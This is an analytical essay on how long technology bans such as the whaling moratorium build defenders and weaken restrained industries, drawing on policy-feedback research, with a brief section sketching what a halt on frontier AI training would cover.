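# How long technology bans create defenders and weaken the industries they restrain, and whether AI would differ

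## What is a technology moratorium, and who has a stake in it?

A moratorium is a ban on an activity that is presented as temporary. Governments have used moratoria to stop nuclear tests and the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, and in 1974 biologists used one to pause some of their own DNA experiments. The ban on commercial whaling is probably the most famous, and it has lasted much longer than its wording suggested. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments jointly regulate whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero and promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider setting other limits. The zero limits began with the 1985/86 season and were still in force when the commission ended its meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, in October 2026 (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

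The ban's review date passed thirty-six years ago. The ban has lasted so long partly because of the rules for ending it, and partly because some people and organisations have an interest in keeping it.

### Moratoria and other kinds of ban

SRM360, an information site on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, defines a moratorium as a temporary prohibition and a ban as a permanent one, though most people call both bans. A moratorium needs no fixed end date, but unlike a permanent ban, it carries an explicit or implied promise that the activity may resume. NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, a US government page, still describes the whaling moratorium as a temporary ban.

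A phase-out carries no such promise. Authorities lower limits to zero in steps, on dates known in advance, and companies can run down their old plant while they invest in a substitute. The 1982 whaling decision looked a little like a phase-out at the start, because it gave the industry three years' notice. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, which contains the decision as adopted, still allowed whalers to take up to 7,072 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere in the 1982/83 season.

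A de facto ban is a rule that makes an activity practically impossible without outlawing it. A licensing law would have this effect if it required a proof of safety that nobody knows how to provide. The phrase can also describe a temporary measure that has become permanent in practice, and Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* applies it to whaling in that sense. The article opposes a moratorium on reflecting sunlight, and it argues that people come to treat moratoria in general as stricter than their terms. Its other example is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a non-binding invitation to governments that many people now describe as a moratorium on climate engineering. The whaling case fits the argument, but two examples chosen by opponents of a moratorium are weak evidence for a general rule.

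In the dispute over deep-seabed mining, the law firm Watson Farley & Williams distinguishes between calls for an outright, open-ended ban, a moratorium until certain conditions are met, and a conditional "precautionary pause". Pradeep Singh, a researcher quoted by RIFS, a research institute in Potsdam, thinks that "moratorium" and "precautionary pause" mean mostly the same thing and that the effect is more important than the name. That seems right about the names, but the choice of conditions does matter. One condition proposed for seabed mining is "broad and informed public support", which no instrument measures. Somebody has to declare the condition met, and a government that never wanted mining can always answer that the support is not yet broad enough. Ending the moratorium on a calendar date leaves less room for this.

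The purpose of a moratorium also affects how easily it can end. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) reviews twelve historical cases, including whaling, and proposes three ideal types. Risk-management moratoria allow time to study a hazard. Bargaining moratoria preserve the status quo while the parties negotiate a deal that could benefit all of them. Principled-conflict moratoria mark important points in a dispute over values. Real cases can mix these purposes, as whaling did from the beginning. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, members could not agree on catch limits because the data were too uncertain, and they also differed over whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better whale counts can settle the disagreement over catch limits, but not the one over whether whaling is acceptable.

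### How the whaling commission makes and changes rules

Fifteen governments, most with whaling interests of their own, signed the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*. Its stated aim, according to the Centre for International Law's text, was to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Each member government has one vote. An attached document, the Schedule, sets the rules on seasons, protected species and catch limits, and members can amend it without renegotiating the treaty. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, but a change to the Schedule needs three-quarters.

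The 1982 decision narrowly met that threshold. The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions (U.S. Congress hearing record, 1982). Abstentions do not count as votes, so the share in favour was 25 out of 32, or 78 per cent. If two of the 25 had voted against the proposal, the share would have dropped below 72 per cent and it would have failed.

Since the zero limits are part of the Schedule, ending them also takes a three-quarters majority. If all 89 of the commission's current members voted, 67 would have to agree to lift the ban, and 23 could prevent it. At the 2024 meeting in Lima, however, only 57 governments had the right to vote by the fourth day, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024). With 57 votes cast, 15 governments could keep the ban in place.

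The three-quarters rule favours whatever is already in the Schedule, whether or not that protects whales. Argentina and Brazil have tried for years to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, but their proposal missed the threshold in 2007 and narrowly missed it again in 2024. The rule also doesn't explain every failed attempt to resume whaling. A package Japan proposed in 2005, which would have lifted the moratorium, got 23 votes in favour and 29 against, with 5 abstentions, so it would have failed under a simple majority too.

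A government that loses a vote on the Schedule can lodge an objection within ninety days of being notified, and any objection opens a further period in which other governments may object. The change then takes effect for every government except the objectors, who are exempt until they withdraw their objections. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the zero catch limits. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan withdrew its own in stages that took effect in 1987 and 1988. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) records that the limits still do not bind Norway or Russia.

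Iceland did not object to the zero catch limits in 1982, but it left the commission in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation against them. Eighteen governments formally objected to the reservation. A member can also leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next month. The convention exempts whaling under national permits for scientific research, and the Schedule sets separate limits for aboriginal hunters who need whales for subsistence.

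These exits make the whaling ban weaker than it sounds, since commercial whaling never became illegal everywhere. They may also have made the ban easier to adopt, because a government that can opt out of a proposal has less reason to fight it.

### What happens if members agree on nothing

Every ban has a default, which is the legal position when the people in charge of it cannot agree on a change. A ban with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, while a ban without one stays until its opponents win a vote to repeal it. Where a decision needs a three-quarters majority, the choice of default can matter more than the balance of opinion. If 60 per cent of governments want a ban and 40 per cent do not, a ban without an expiry date stays in force, but one with an expiry date lapses because its supporters are too few to renew it.

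The 1982 text set the limits at zero for the first season "and thereafter", with no end date. It required the commission to carry out an assessment and "consider" other limits by 1990, but set no consequence if the commission then left the ban unchanged.

The whaling Schedule has used several different defaults over the years:

| Measure | Position if members agree on nothing |
|---|---|
| Zero commercial catch limits, adopted 1982 | The ban stays |
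| Indian Ocean Sanctuary, as worded in 1989 | The ban ends on 24 October 1992 |
| Southern Ocean Sanctuary, adopted 1994 | The ban stays, with a review every ten years |
| Aboriginal catch limits for 2019 to 2025 | The permission runs out |
| Aboriginal catch limits from 2026 | The permission continues for six more years, on conditions |

The Indian Ocean Sanctuary was due to lapse but became a ban with no end date. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1989) gave the sanctuary an end date "unless the Commission decides otherwise". By 2018 the end date in the Schedule had been replaced by a review due in 2002. At the 2002 meeting, members agreed to continue the prohibition and did not discuss whether to set a date for another review. An expiry date makes members decide whether to keep a ban, but supporters with enough votes can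 use that decision to remove the date.

Aboriginal hunters gained from a change in the opposite direction. Their catch limits used to cover a fixed number of years, after which they needed a new agreement. The limits now renew automatically if the commission's scientists advise that the hunt will not harm the stock, the country concerned requests no change, and the commission finds that the hunt is continuing as before. The first such renewal went through in 2024 without debate.

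Commercial whalers never got such a rule, although the scientific work promised in the 1982 decision went ahead. The commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years on a method for setting safe catch limits, and the commission endorsed it in 1994. Members had also agreed that a system of inspectors and observers must be in place before anyone used the method. They negotiated over that system for more than a decade, including over DNA registers and who would pay the observers. In 2004 the commission's chair proposed a package that would have reversed the default by ending the zero limits on a specified day. Some governments objected to linking agreement on an inspection system to lifting the ban, and by 2007 the commission recognised that the talks had reached an impasse. The zero limits continued because members had not agreed on a replacement.

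In 1982, members could have chosen a different way for the moratorium to end. According to the Just Security article, a moratorium can end after a fixed term, when set conditions are met, or through a defined decision procedure, and the choice depends on motive. People who want time for research and people who want the activity never to happen can vote for the same moratorium, but the first group will accept a short fixed term, while the second will try to make the ban as hard as possible to undo.

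### Who gains from a ban and who loses by it

A constituency for a policy is a group with a lasting stake in it and some ability to defend or attack it. Long bans tend to have three kinds of defenders.

Campaign groups are the most visible stakeholders. Some work from outside government, such as the Animal Welfare Institute, whose page *Commercial Whaling* ranks the whaling moratorium among the most effective decisions an international body has ever made for wildlife. Others join government delegations. Australia's official delegation to the 2024 whaling meeting included a campaign manager from the Australian Marine Conservation Society and a representative of Humane Society International.

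Competing industries are businesses that earn more because a ban keeps the forbidden activity out of the market. The clearest example is a manufacturer whose product replaces a banned one. The nearest equivalent in whaling is whale watching, which Eurofish Magazine's *Whales face various environmental pressures* (2026) credits with some influence on public opinion and tourism policy in coastal regions. Whale watching fits the definition only loosely, because tour operators and whalers rely on the same animals but serve different customers.

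Treaty bodies are the commissions and committees that run an agreement, along with the treaty secretariat, the permanent staff who work between meetings. The whaling commission's work now extends well beyond whaling. The International Whaling Commission (2025) reported to the United Nations that it had trained more than 1,700 people from 43 countries to free whales from fishing gear, and that it keeps a database of ship strikes and advises on whale watching. Staff and scientists have careers in this work. They may not need the ban, though, because a commission that licensed whaling would have to set catch limits and organise inspectors.

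The other side is the restrained industry, meaning the companies, workers and suppliers whose activity the ban forbids. It can lose its equipment first. A factory ship, which processes whales at sea, costs its owner money every season it sits in port, so under an open-ended ban the owner has good reason to scrap or convert it. The industry can also lose skills. A harpoon gunner learns to judge range and timing from a moving deck. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, so a manual will not replace gunners who retire before training anyone.

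The industry can also lose lobbying strength, because a smaller industry has fewer employers and workers to lobby for it. Brazil may be an example. In the early 1980s, its government objected to a rule against using one type of harpoon on minke whales. It withdrew the objection in 1992, and by 2006 it was asking for a whale sanctuary. The dates alone don't prove that the moratorium caused the change, because an industry failing for other reasons also sells its ships and loses political support.

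### What a halt on AI training would mean

Some researchers and campaigners have proposed a moratorium on part of AI development. A training halt is a binding stop on training more capable frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. To train one, a developer runs large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model learns from data. The finished model then runs on similar chips to answer its users, and the computing capacity for both jobs is called compute. The drafters of a halt would have to say whether it also covers further training that makes an existing model more capable. A halt could exempt smaller models and safety research, and it could leave existing models in service, so that companies could keep selling access to them and customers could keep building products with them. A measure that also switched off existing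 models would be much broader. Drafters would also have to decide whether the halt expires on a set date unless governments renew it, or stands until governments agree that some condition has been met, such as evidence that developers can control the next generation of models.

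## How can a ban change the politics that decide when it ends?

An existing policy can change the politics that follow it, an effect called policy feedback. Most accounts of law-making describe the opposite direction, in which groups press a government to adopt a rule. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described policy feedback in a 1935 book on American tariffs, writing that "new policies create a new politics". Feedback is self-reinforcing when a policy strengthens its own support, and self-undermining when it builds opposition.

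A tariff, like a ban, helps some businesses by keeping others out. The American Civil War ended in 1865, but the average duty on taxed imports rose from 36 per cent in 1864 to 47 per cent in 1870, and it stayed near that level for forty years. Part of the rise occurred because many duties were fixed sums, which became a larger share of import values as prices fell. But the wartime tariff had also created defenders. Many manufacturers had grown up under its protection, feared the return of foreign competition, and were ready to oppose any large cut.

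### How a policy builds support

In *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), the sociologist Theda Skocpol found a similar pattern in pensions for Union veterans of the same war. After Congress made the pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand more. Their association, the Grand Army of the Republic, gained members and set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), Pierson reviewed this book and three others and concluded that interest groups often seem to follow policies rather than precede them. Policies give groups resources and a reason to organise, and also influence how people understand the world.

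A pension builds strong support because the money arrives regularly, and recipients know where it comes from and would notice at once if it stopped. A ban usually benefits the public by preventing some harm, and people rarely know that they would have suffered it. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013), a study of why major American laws fail to take root, argues that people who each gain only a little from a law seldom become an effective force. A ban should therefore build weaker support than a pension does, and its organised support should come from smaller groups with something definite to gain, such as competing industries and campaign groups.

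A ban can also change what people think is normal. In surveys that followed people over time in France, Germany and the Netherlands, support for smoking bans rose after the bans came in. Julianna Pacheco (2013) compared American states, which adopted their bans at different times, and found that after a ban people became more likely to see second-hand smoke as harmful and to look down on smokers. This is some of the best evidence that a prohibition can build its own support. But non-smokers notice the cleaner air every day, and most bans have no benefit as easy to notice.

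New policies also organise their opponents. Pierson takes his example from David Vogel's history of American business in the 1970s. Congress passed regulations that applied to many industries at once, and executives who had little else in common began to see a shared interest. They founded or revived bodies such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. A ban on a single activity threatens fewer companies, so it should leave the restrained industry more isolated, unless other industries think they might be restrained next.

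### Officials and investments

Policy feedback can also work through the government's own staff. As Civil War pensions expanded, the Bureau of Pensions became one of the largest agencies in the federal government, and its officials had reason to want the programme to continue. Officials' skills can matter as much as their interests. When the Great Depression began, Sweden already had officials who ran public works, and it moved towards creating jobs. Britain's administration was built for unemployment insurance, so it was better suited to expanding benefits.

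A government that has enforced a ban for twenty years has inspectors who know how to find the forbidden activity, but perhaps nobody who has ever licensed it. Ending the ban would then mean building a licensing body from very little, which is an obstacle even if no official lobbies against the change. But Pierson considers this the least well established of the channels he reviews, and expects it mainly where a policy needs intrusive and complex administration. A ban that requires constant inspection of private sites would create many more specialists than one that customs officers can enforce with their existing powers.

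Lock-in depends on what people build and buy because of a policy. Pierson took the idea from economic historians who studied why a technology can keep its lead over better rivals, with the QWERTY keyboard as the usual example. This lock-in happens when set-up costs are high, people improve with practice, each user gains from doing what others do, and people back the option they expect to win. In politics, Pierson points to American pensions, where today's workers pay for today's retired people. A switch to private saving would make one generation pay twice, for its parents and for itself, and Pierson thinks this helped to defeat Ronald Reagan's hopes of restructuring the system. Britain's earnings-related scheme was less mature, and Margaret Thatcher's government was able to move much further towards private pensions.

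Under a ban, customers redesign their equipment around a substitute, and suppliers build plants to make it. Once the restrained industry has scrapped its own equipment, anyone who wanted to return would have to pay the set-up costs again. Investors' expectations may matter more than either of these changes. If investors expect a ban to last, they won't fund a comeback, and the government has less reason to lift the ban when no industry is waiting to return.

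Some bans create very little lock-in. China's one-child policy had visible drawbacks and had not required heavy investment in new infrastructure, so ending it cost the economy little. A ban on a product that people have not yet begun to use might also create little lock-in, because nobody has had to replace it.

### Small groups with a lot at stake

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones. Suppose that lifting a ban would earn five companies $20 million each and cost each of 100 million people $2. The public would lose twice as much as the companies gained. But any one company could fund a $5 million campaign alone and still profit, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $2. Large groups can overcome this disadvantage by offering something that only members receive. The American Association of Retired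 Persons, now one of the strongest lobbies in the United States, attracted members by selling them health insurance.

On Olson's logic alone, a restrained industry should usually get its ban repealed, because its losses are concentrated while the public's gains are spread thinly. For the ban to last, something has to offset that advantage. The industry's stake may shrink as its companies close or move into other work, or a few people on the other side, such as a campaign group's paid staff or the owners of a competing industry, may acquire a large stake of their own.

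*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) described what happens when both sorts of defender want the same rule. Bruce Yandle was an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, and had noticed that businesses often want the protection of regulation more than they want relief from it. The title comes from American restrictions on alcohol, including Prohibition. According to the Independent Institute's summary, Baptists supported the restrictions because they thought alcohol was evil, while bootleggers, who sold it illegally, earned more because of them. The moral campaigners give politicians a reason they can state in public. The businesses have money at stake, so they keep following the issue after the public has moved on. Yandle later argued that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, in an article quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014).

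Yandle listed technological change among the things from which industry and labour want protection, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025). A company that fears a new technology can therefore gain from a ban that others propose on grounds of safety or morality, and it may never have to mention its own interest. The label "bootlegger" fits such companies a little loosely, because actual bootleggers sold the forbidden product and needed incomplete enforcement, whereas a company selling a substitute wants strict enforcement.

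In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory". One obvious weakness is that almost every rule makes money for somebody, so finding a business that profits from a ban doesn't show that the business keeps it in place. The moral side of the coalition can also change. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper based on its author's years in several US administrations, finds the pattern everywhere but reports that the winning moral arguments vary a great deal between administrations.

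Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last longer when they break up the losing interests that would otherwise reverse them. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and, in the same law, scheduled the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected them from competition. Some airline executives still wanted regulated prices in 1983, as Yandle remarked. But airlines that could not cope with competition merged or went out of business, and the survivors reorganised around it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left lobbyists and the procedures for passing tax bills as they were, and Congress has since filled the tax code with loopholes again.

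A ban can damage the old interests more than deregulation did, because it can stop their income completely. It is also less likely to win them over, because a company whose only product is illegal has no stake in the new system, as the surviving airlines had, unless it can sell the replacement. A company with other profitable products can keep its lobbyists and wait for the ban to end.

### An invented example

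The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an industry has 80 units of organised political strength, meaning money, staff and allies, and the people who want to ban its technology have 20. A disaster or scandal brings in the wider public for a few months, and the government passes the ban against the industry's wishes. The public then loses interest, and whether the ban lasts depends on organised strength. The industry's strength falls by 10 per cent a year, and that of the ban's defenders grows by 5 per cent a year.

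At the start the industry is 4 times as strong as the defenders. Each year that ratio falls to 0.90/1.05, or about 86 per cent, of what it was. The industry has three-quarters of the total strength when the ratio is 3, and half when the ratio is 1. The time *t*, in years, for the ratio to fall from 4 to some lower value *r* is:

*t* = ln(4/*r*) ÷ ln(1.05/0.90)

For *r* = 3 this gives 0.288 ÷ 0.154, or about 1.9 years. For *r* = 1 it gives 1.386 ÷ 0.154, or about 9 years, by which time each side has 31 units.

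If repeal takes three-quarters of the votes, as it does in the whaling commission, and each side's share of the votes matches its share of the strength, then less than two years into the ban the industry loses the power to end it. The defenders are by then a blocking minority, too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop one, although the industry is still nearly three times as strong. At a review after five years, the industry would have about 65 per cent of the strength, enough to repeal the ban by a simple majority but not by three-quarters.

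Changing the growth rates changes the timing a good deal:

| Industry, change per year | Defenders, change per year | Years until industry has less than three-quarters | Years until industry has less than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | +5% | 1.9 | 9 |
| 0 | +5% | 5.9 | 28 |
| −10% | 0 | 2.7 | 13 |
| −10% | −5% | 5.3 | 26 |
| −10% | −10% | never | never |

At these rates, the industry's decline matters more than the defenders' growth. In the last row, the defenders lose strength as fast as the industry does, so the industry keeps its 80 per cent and can repeal the ban at any vote.

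The example leaves out governments' own reasons for voting as they do, customers who miss the product, and companies in other countries that would like to enter the market. It also keeps the rates constant, although an industry close to ruin might spend everything it has left on one campaign, or a second disaster might renew public concern. Finally, it attributes the whole decline to the ban. If the industry was already shrinking by 8 per cent a year, the ban accounts for only 2 of the 10 percentage points, and most of the shift would have happened anyway.

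### Why the effect often fails

Patashnik and Zelizer think political scientists have made feedback look more reliable than it is. They quote the political scientist Andrea Campbell's complaint that researchers have mostly chosen cases in which feedback appeared. Any study of famous long bans has the same problem, because it leaves out moratoriums that governments quietly dropped after two years.

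In their account, a law may fail to take root because its benefits are too small or arrive too late, because it passed narrowly, or because its opponents kept their institutions. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened American bank regulation after the financial crisis, left the industry's power base intact. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on it. Regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 rule-making deadlines that had passed by September 2013. The banks were still profitable and could afford to contest the details for years. An industry that keeps most of its revenue under a ban could likewise contest the rules that implement it.

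Laws passed in a crisis can also lose support when the crisis ends. Congress created the Civilian Conservation Corps in 1933 to give work to unemployed young men, and treated it as temporary, with short-term funding and no permanent place in the government. When the Second World War drew in the same young men, politicians no longer saw a need for the program. A moratorium is open to the same argument from the start, because its supporters have presented it as temporary.

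Feedback can also weaken support for a policy. Civil War pensions created a powerful lobby, but middle-class reformers came to see them as scandalous political patronage, and Skocpol argues that the memory of them held back federal social spending for decades. Grace Skogstad (2017) found that a coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups backed the European Union's biofuels policy in its early years. Part of the coalition turned against the policy as people learned more about its effects on land use and food prices, and the EU cut its support without ending it. Leah Stokes (2020) found that U.S. fossil-fuel companies and electric utilities had underestimated some state clean-energy laws and fought them only once they understood the cost.

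Bans seem especially prone to this. The harms, such as lost jobs, higher prices or an illegal trade, begin at once and fall on people who know the ban caused them. The benefits may come years later and may be impossible to observe. A ban can also create opponents who had no interest in the subject before, such as a manufacturer that can no longer get a component. Costs that voters can see can help undo a law. In 1988 the US Congress added prescription-drug cover to Medicare, the health programme for older people, and charged better-off pensioners up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would have to pay the maximum, support collapsed even among those who stood to gain, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

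Companies also have more to gain from fighting a ban when its costs come early, before they have adapted to it. This suggests that a ban is most at risk in its first few years, and that if it survives them, fewer opponents will still have equipment and staff ready for work.

Figures for American spending programmes fit that pattern only roughly. Berry, Burden and Howell, whose work Patashnik and Zelizer cite, found that a programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and that the risk then slowly declines. The risk is higher when the party balance in Congress has changed since the programme began. At that rate, about nine in ten programmes last ten years. Spending programmes have recipients who can defend them, so bans may well be less durable. But a policy that lasts is not necessarily sustained by feedback. Repealing anything takes time and votes, and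 many policies may continue because nobody makes the effort.

### What would count as evidence

The people who won a ban may have been powerful before it passed. A strong road lobby, for example, might persuade a government to reserve fuel taxes for roads, and the country might then spend heavily on roads for decades. The reserved tax may have caused the spending, or the lobby may have caused both. In the same way, an environmental movement strong enough to pass a ban may be strong enough to keep it, even if the ban did not make the movement any stronger.

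To show that a ban created a defender, researchers have to establish that a group did not exist or did not care about the subject before the ban, that it gains income, members, jobs or standing from the ban, and that it affected a decision to keep the ban. Founding dates, old budgets and earlier public statements can establish the first point, and accounts and membership figures can usually establish the second. Pierson recommends following the policy forward to the groups it helped, and also tracing each group's resources back to see whether the policy supplied them.

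Influence on a decision is the hardest condition to prove. A group may issue press releases before every vote without changing any of the results. Better evidence would be a government switching sides after the group lobbied it, a delegate recording the reason for a vote, or sponsors withdrawing a repeal proposal because of the group's opposition. A group that campaigned for the ban before it was adopted fails the first condition, but if the ban made the group much larger, only that growth counts as feedback.

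This test would miss lock-in, because a locked-in ban may have no active defenders or serious challengers. To detect lock-in, Pierson suggests comparing the case with a similar one in which it did not occur. For a ban, that could be a country that never adopted it, or one that lifted it before the industry scrapped its equipment.

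## Who defends the whaling ban, and what do they gain from it?

Only governments vote in the International Whaling Commission, so everyone else who wants to keep the whaling ban has to work through them. Campaign groups, whale-watching companies and the commission's staff have some stake in the ban. The ban turned a group into a defender only if the group had little interest in whaling before 1982, gained from the ban, and then affected a decision to keep it.

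### Campaign groups at the meetings

More than a hundred organisations have observer status at the International Whaling Commission, according to its 2025 report to the United Nations. Their rights have grown during the ban. In 2011 members adopted an experimental procedure for observers to take part in plenary sessions, and in 2016 they let observers into some meetings between the main sessions.

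Penniman, Harris and Pinto-Bazurco (2024), in *Summary of the 69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission*, reported that anti-whaling observers mostly spoke jointly at the 2024 meeting in Lima. OceanCare, a Swiss organisation, spoke for 17 groups against a proposal to work towards lifting the ban, and Whale and Dolphin Conservation spoke for 18 against a resolution on whale meat and food security. Two other observers, the IWMC World Conservation Trust and the Global Guardian Trust, urged members to adopt the proposal on lifting the ban.

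A few campaigners get closer to the decisions by joining a national delegation. Alexia Wellbelove was one of two on Australia's. She wrote in *Progress not shaken at 69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission* (2024) that "pro-conservation countries" discussed the two pro-whaling resolutions in detail before the sponsors withdrew them. A seat on a delegation gives a group access to talks like these. It probably didn't change Australia's position, because Australia was already one of the firmest opponents of whaling.

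Groups on both sides of the dispute also fund coverage of the commission's meetings. The Animal Welfare Institute and the Opes Oceani Foundation both helped to fund the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's coverage of the Lima meeting, where the foundation's representative objected to governments treating commercial whaling as "wrong in principle". The Animal Welfare Institute also announced £30,000 for the commission and £10,000 for its core funds, and asked others to match the second sum. Antigua and Barbuda, which leads the attempts to lift the ban, worried that groups paying for specialised projects could skew the commission's work, and wanted donors to pay into the general fund.

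Campaigning against whaling doesn't guarantee a group access to meetings. In Lima, members agreed by consensus to refuse observer status to Sea Shepherd, which is known for obstructing whaling ships, on the grounds that it "would not contribute constructively".

Campaigners were already pressing for a moratorium in 1972, when governments first discussed one at a United Nations conference in Stockholm, ten years before the commission voted for it. Some of today's organisations were founded after the ban, including Whale and Dolphin Conservation (1987) and OceanCare (1989). Their founding dates alone do not show that they exist because of the ban, since the public concern that helped to pass it could also have led people to start new groups.

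### The compromise that failed in 2010

The best evidence that campaign groups affected a decision comes from 2010. After nearly three years of talks, the commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year truce. Norway, Iceland and Japan would substantially reduce their catches, and in return the commission would accept and supervise their whaling. The zero catch limits would have stayed in the Schedule throughout. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, wrote that the whaling countries would gain in principle and their opponents would get fewer dead whales.

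Campaign groups fought the proposal. In *IWC’s decision to run IWC62 behind closed doors*, the World Society for the Protection of Animals (WSPA) complained that the talks shut out civil society and the media, and cited the hundreds of thousands of people who had called for a permanent end to commercial whaling. When the talks collapsed at Agadir, Morocco, anti-whaling groups celebrated the ban's survival, although Taipei Times (2010) reported that thousands of whales would still die each year.

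Joji Morishita, who has represented Japan in the commission, blames the groups, which he says put strong pressure on anti-whaling governments and spread the false idea that a deal would end the moratorium. The moratorium would have stayed in the legal text, as he says, but for ten years the commission would have approved catches it had refused since 1986. A campaigner could reasonably call that the end of the ban in practice.

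Some disagreements also had little to do with campaigners. Japan said a main obstacle was the demand that it end its Antarctic whaling programme. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over that programme in 2010, and later won. The acting chair reported that "fundamental positions remained very much apart". Campaigners made a compromise politically riskier in countries such as Australia, where the press was also hostile, but no delegate is on record as changing sides because of them. They probably had some influence in 2010, but how much is unknown.

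### Do campaign groups need whaling for their income?

Morishita also makes a harsher charge, that many groups want the conflict to continue because it brings them donations and media attention. He cites no financial accounts. Published accounts would not easily show how much of a group's income depends on whales, because charities usually report income by type, such as donations, legacies and grants, and seldom by the campaign that attracted it.

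Groups do raise money by campaigning against whaling. The German organisation Pro Wildlife ran a daily blog from the 2026 meeting in Hobart, *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (Kämmerer, 2026), which ended with an appeal to readers to help protect whales. But Pro Wildlife also campaigns for apes, bears, elephants, parrots and pangolins. The Environmental Investigation Agency, another regular at the meetings, also works on tigers, illegal logging and refrigerant gases. Organisations like these would lose a well-known campaign if whaling ended, but they would still have their other work.

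Morishita's charge would explain why the groups rejected the 2010 deal, but a moral objection to whaling explains it equally well and more simply. Someone who thinks killing whales is wrong will refuse to license it, whatever happens to donations. A better test is how groups behave when they could win outright, since a group that depended on the conflict would be in no hurry to end it. In Iceland, campaigners have protested for years against one of the world's last three commercial whaling industries, even though success would leave them with fewer whalers to campaign against. That counts against Morishita's charge, at least in its strong form.

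Campaign groups are therefore a poor example of a defender created by the ban. They already cared about whaling before it, and in the following decades they gained access, publicity and probably some income. Only those gains could be an effect of the ban, and nobody has measured them.

### Whale watching

The standard figures on whale watching come from a study published in 2009 by the International Fund for Animal Welfare, a campaign group. It estimated that 13 million people in 119 countries and territories went whale watching in 2008 and spent $2.1 billion, up from about 9 million people and $1 billion in 1998. Less than half of the $2.1 billion went on tickets, and the rest went on things such as hotels and travel. The group wanted to show that whales are worth more alive than dead, so it had a reason to estimate high. Even so, whale watching is a far larger business than commercial whaling.

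Whale watching began before the ban. Boats in California started taking paying passengers to see gray whales in 1955, when the commission's rules already protected that species from commercial hunting. Humpbacks, the main attraction in many other places, had been off limits to commercial whalers since the 1960s. The 1982 decision therefore changed little for these species. It may have helped whale watching by keeping whalers away from minke whales and by making people used to thinking of whales as live animals, but the growth of tourism explains most of the rise in the number of whale watchers.

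Iceland is the best place to look for a conflict between the two businesses, because whalers and tour boats there have wanted the same minke whales in the same bay. Yet whale watching grew through the return of commercial whaling in 2006. Iceland had about 30,000 whale watchers in 1998 and 115,000 in 2008, according to the 2009 study. The rise in foreign visitors evidently affected whale watching more than whaling did.

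The operators still objected. Their association, IceWhale, joined the International Fund for Animal Welfare in asking tourists not to eat whale meat, and pressed the government to close more of Faxaflói, the bay outside Reykjavik, to whaling. The fisheries minister enlarged the closed area in 2017. Three years later the company that hunted minke whales stopped for good, saying that it now had to go further offshore, which cost too much. A competing business had helped to end a restrained industry, but it did so through an Icelandic rule. The international ban by then did not bind Iceland, because of the country's reservation.

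AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reports that Iceland's government will submit a bill in February that could outlaw whaling, after years of protests by animal welfare campaigners and Hollywood celebrities.

Within the commission, others use whale watching mostly as an argument. In 2006 the Antigua Barbuda Independent Tourism Corporation belonged to Whalewatch, a coalition of anti-whaling groups, although Antigua's government sided with the whaling countries. At Lima the Dominican Republic argued that a South Atlantic whale sanctuary would help tourism, and Britain encouraged whaling countries to turn to "the non-lethal use of whales". A government that opposes whaling on moral grounds can now also point to an industry that makes money from live whales. But tour operators have not visibly changed any government's vote on the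 moratorium, and most work in places where nobody would hunt whales if it ended.

### The commission and its staff

The secretariat does not seem to have enriched itself through the ban. The British government helps pay the rent on its offices outside Cambridge, and in 2024 the secretariat was short of money. Penniman and colleagues report that governments' contributions had lagged behind inflation for a decade, leaving a gap of almost £2 million. The Scientific Committee, up to 200 whale biologists who advise the commission, had lost 30 per cent of its research budget and 62 per cent of its meeting budget. The budget committee asked for increases of 5 per cent a year and got 3 per cent, so it dropped plans for more statistical staff, put off a new database and cut travel. The executive secretary, Martha Rojas Urrego, said that her staff were stretched beyond capacity in many areas.

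The range of the commission's work has grown. In 2011 it set up a programme to free entangled whales, in 2014 it began work on underwater noise, and in 2016 it started an initiative on bycatch, the accidental capture of whales and dolphins in fishing gear. All three began after the talks on inspecting commercial whalers had failed. The commission also trains people to deal with stranded whales and advises whale-watching companies on how to approach the animals.

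In a March 2026 statement to NAMMCO, a smaller North Atlantic body that includes Norway and Iceland, the IWC (2026) described bycatch as the greatest single threat to whales and dolphins. But the commission has no regulatory authority over fishing or shipping, so it can train, advise and collect data, but has to persuade others to act. None of the new work depends on the zero catch limits.

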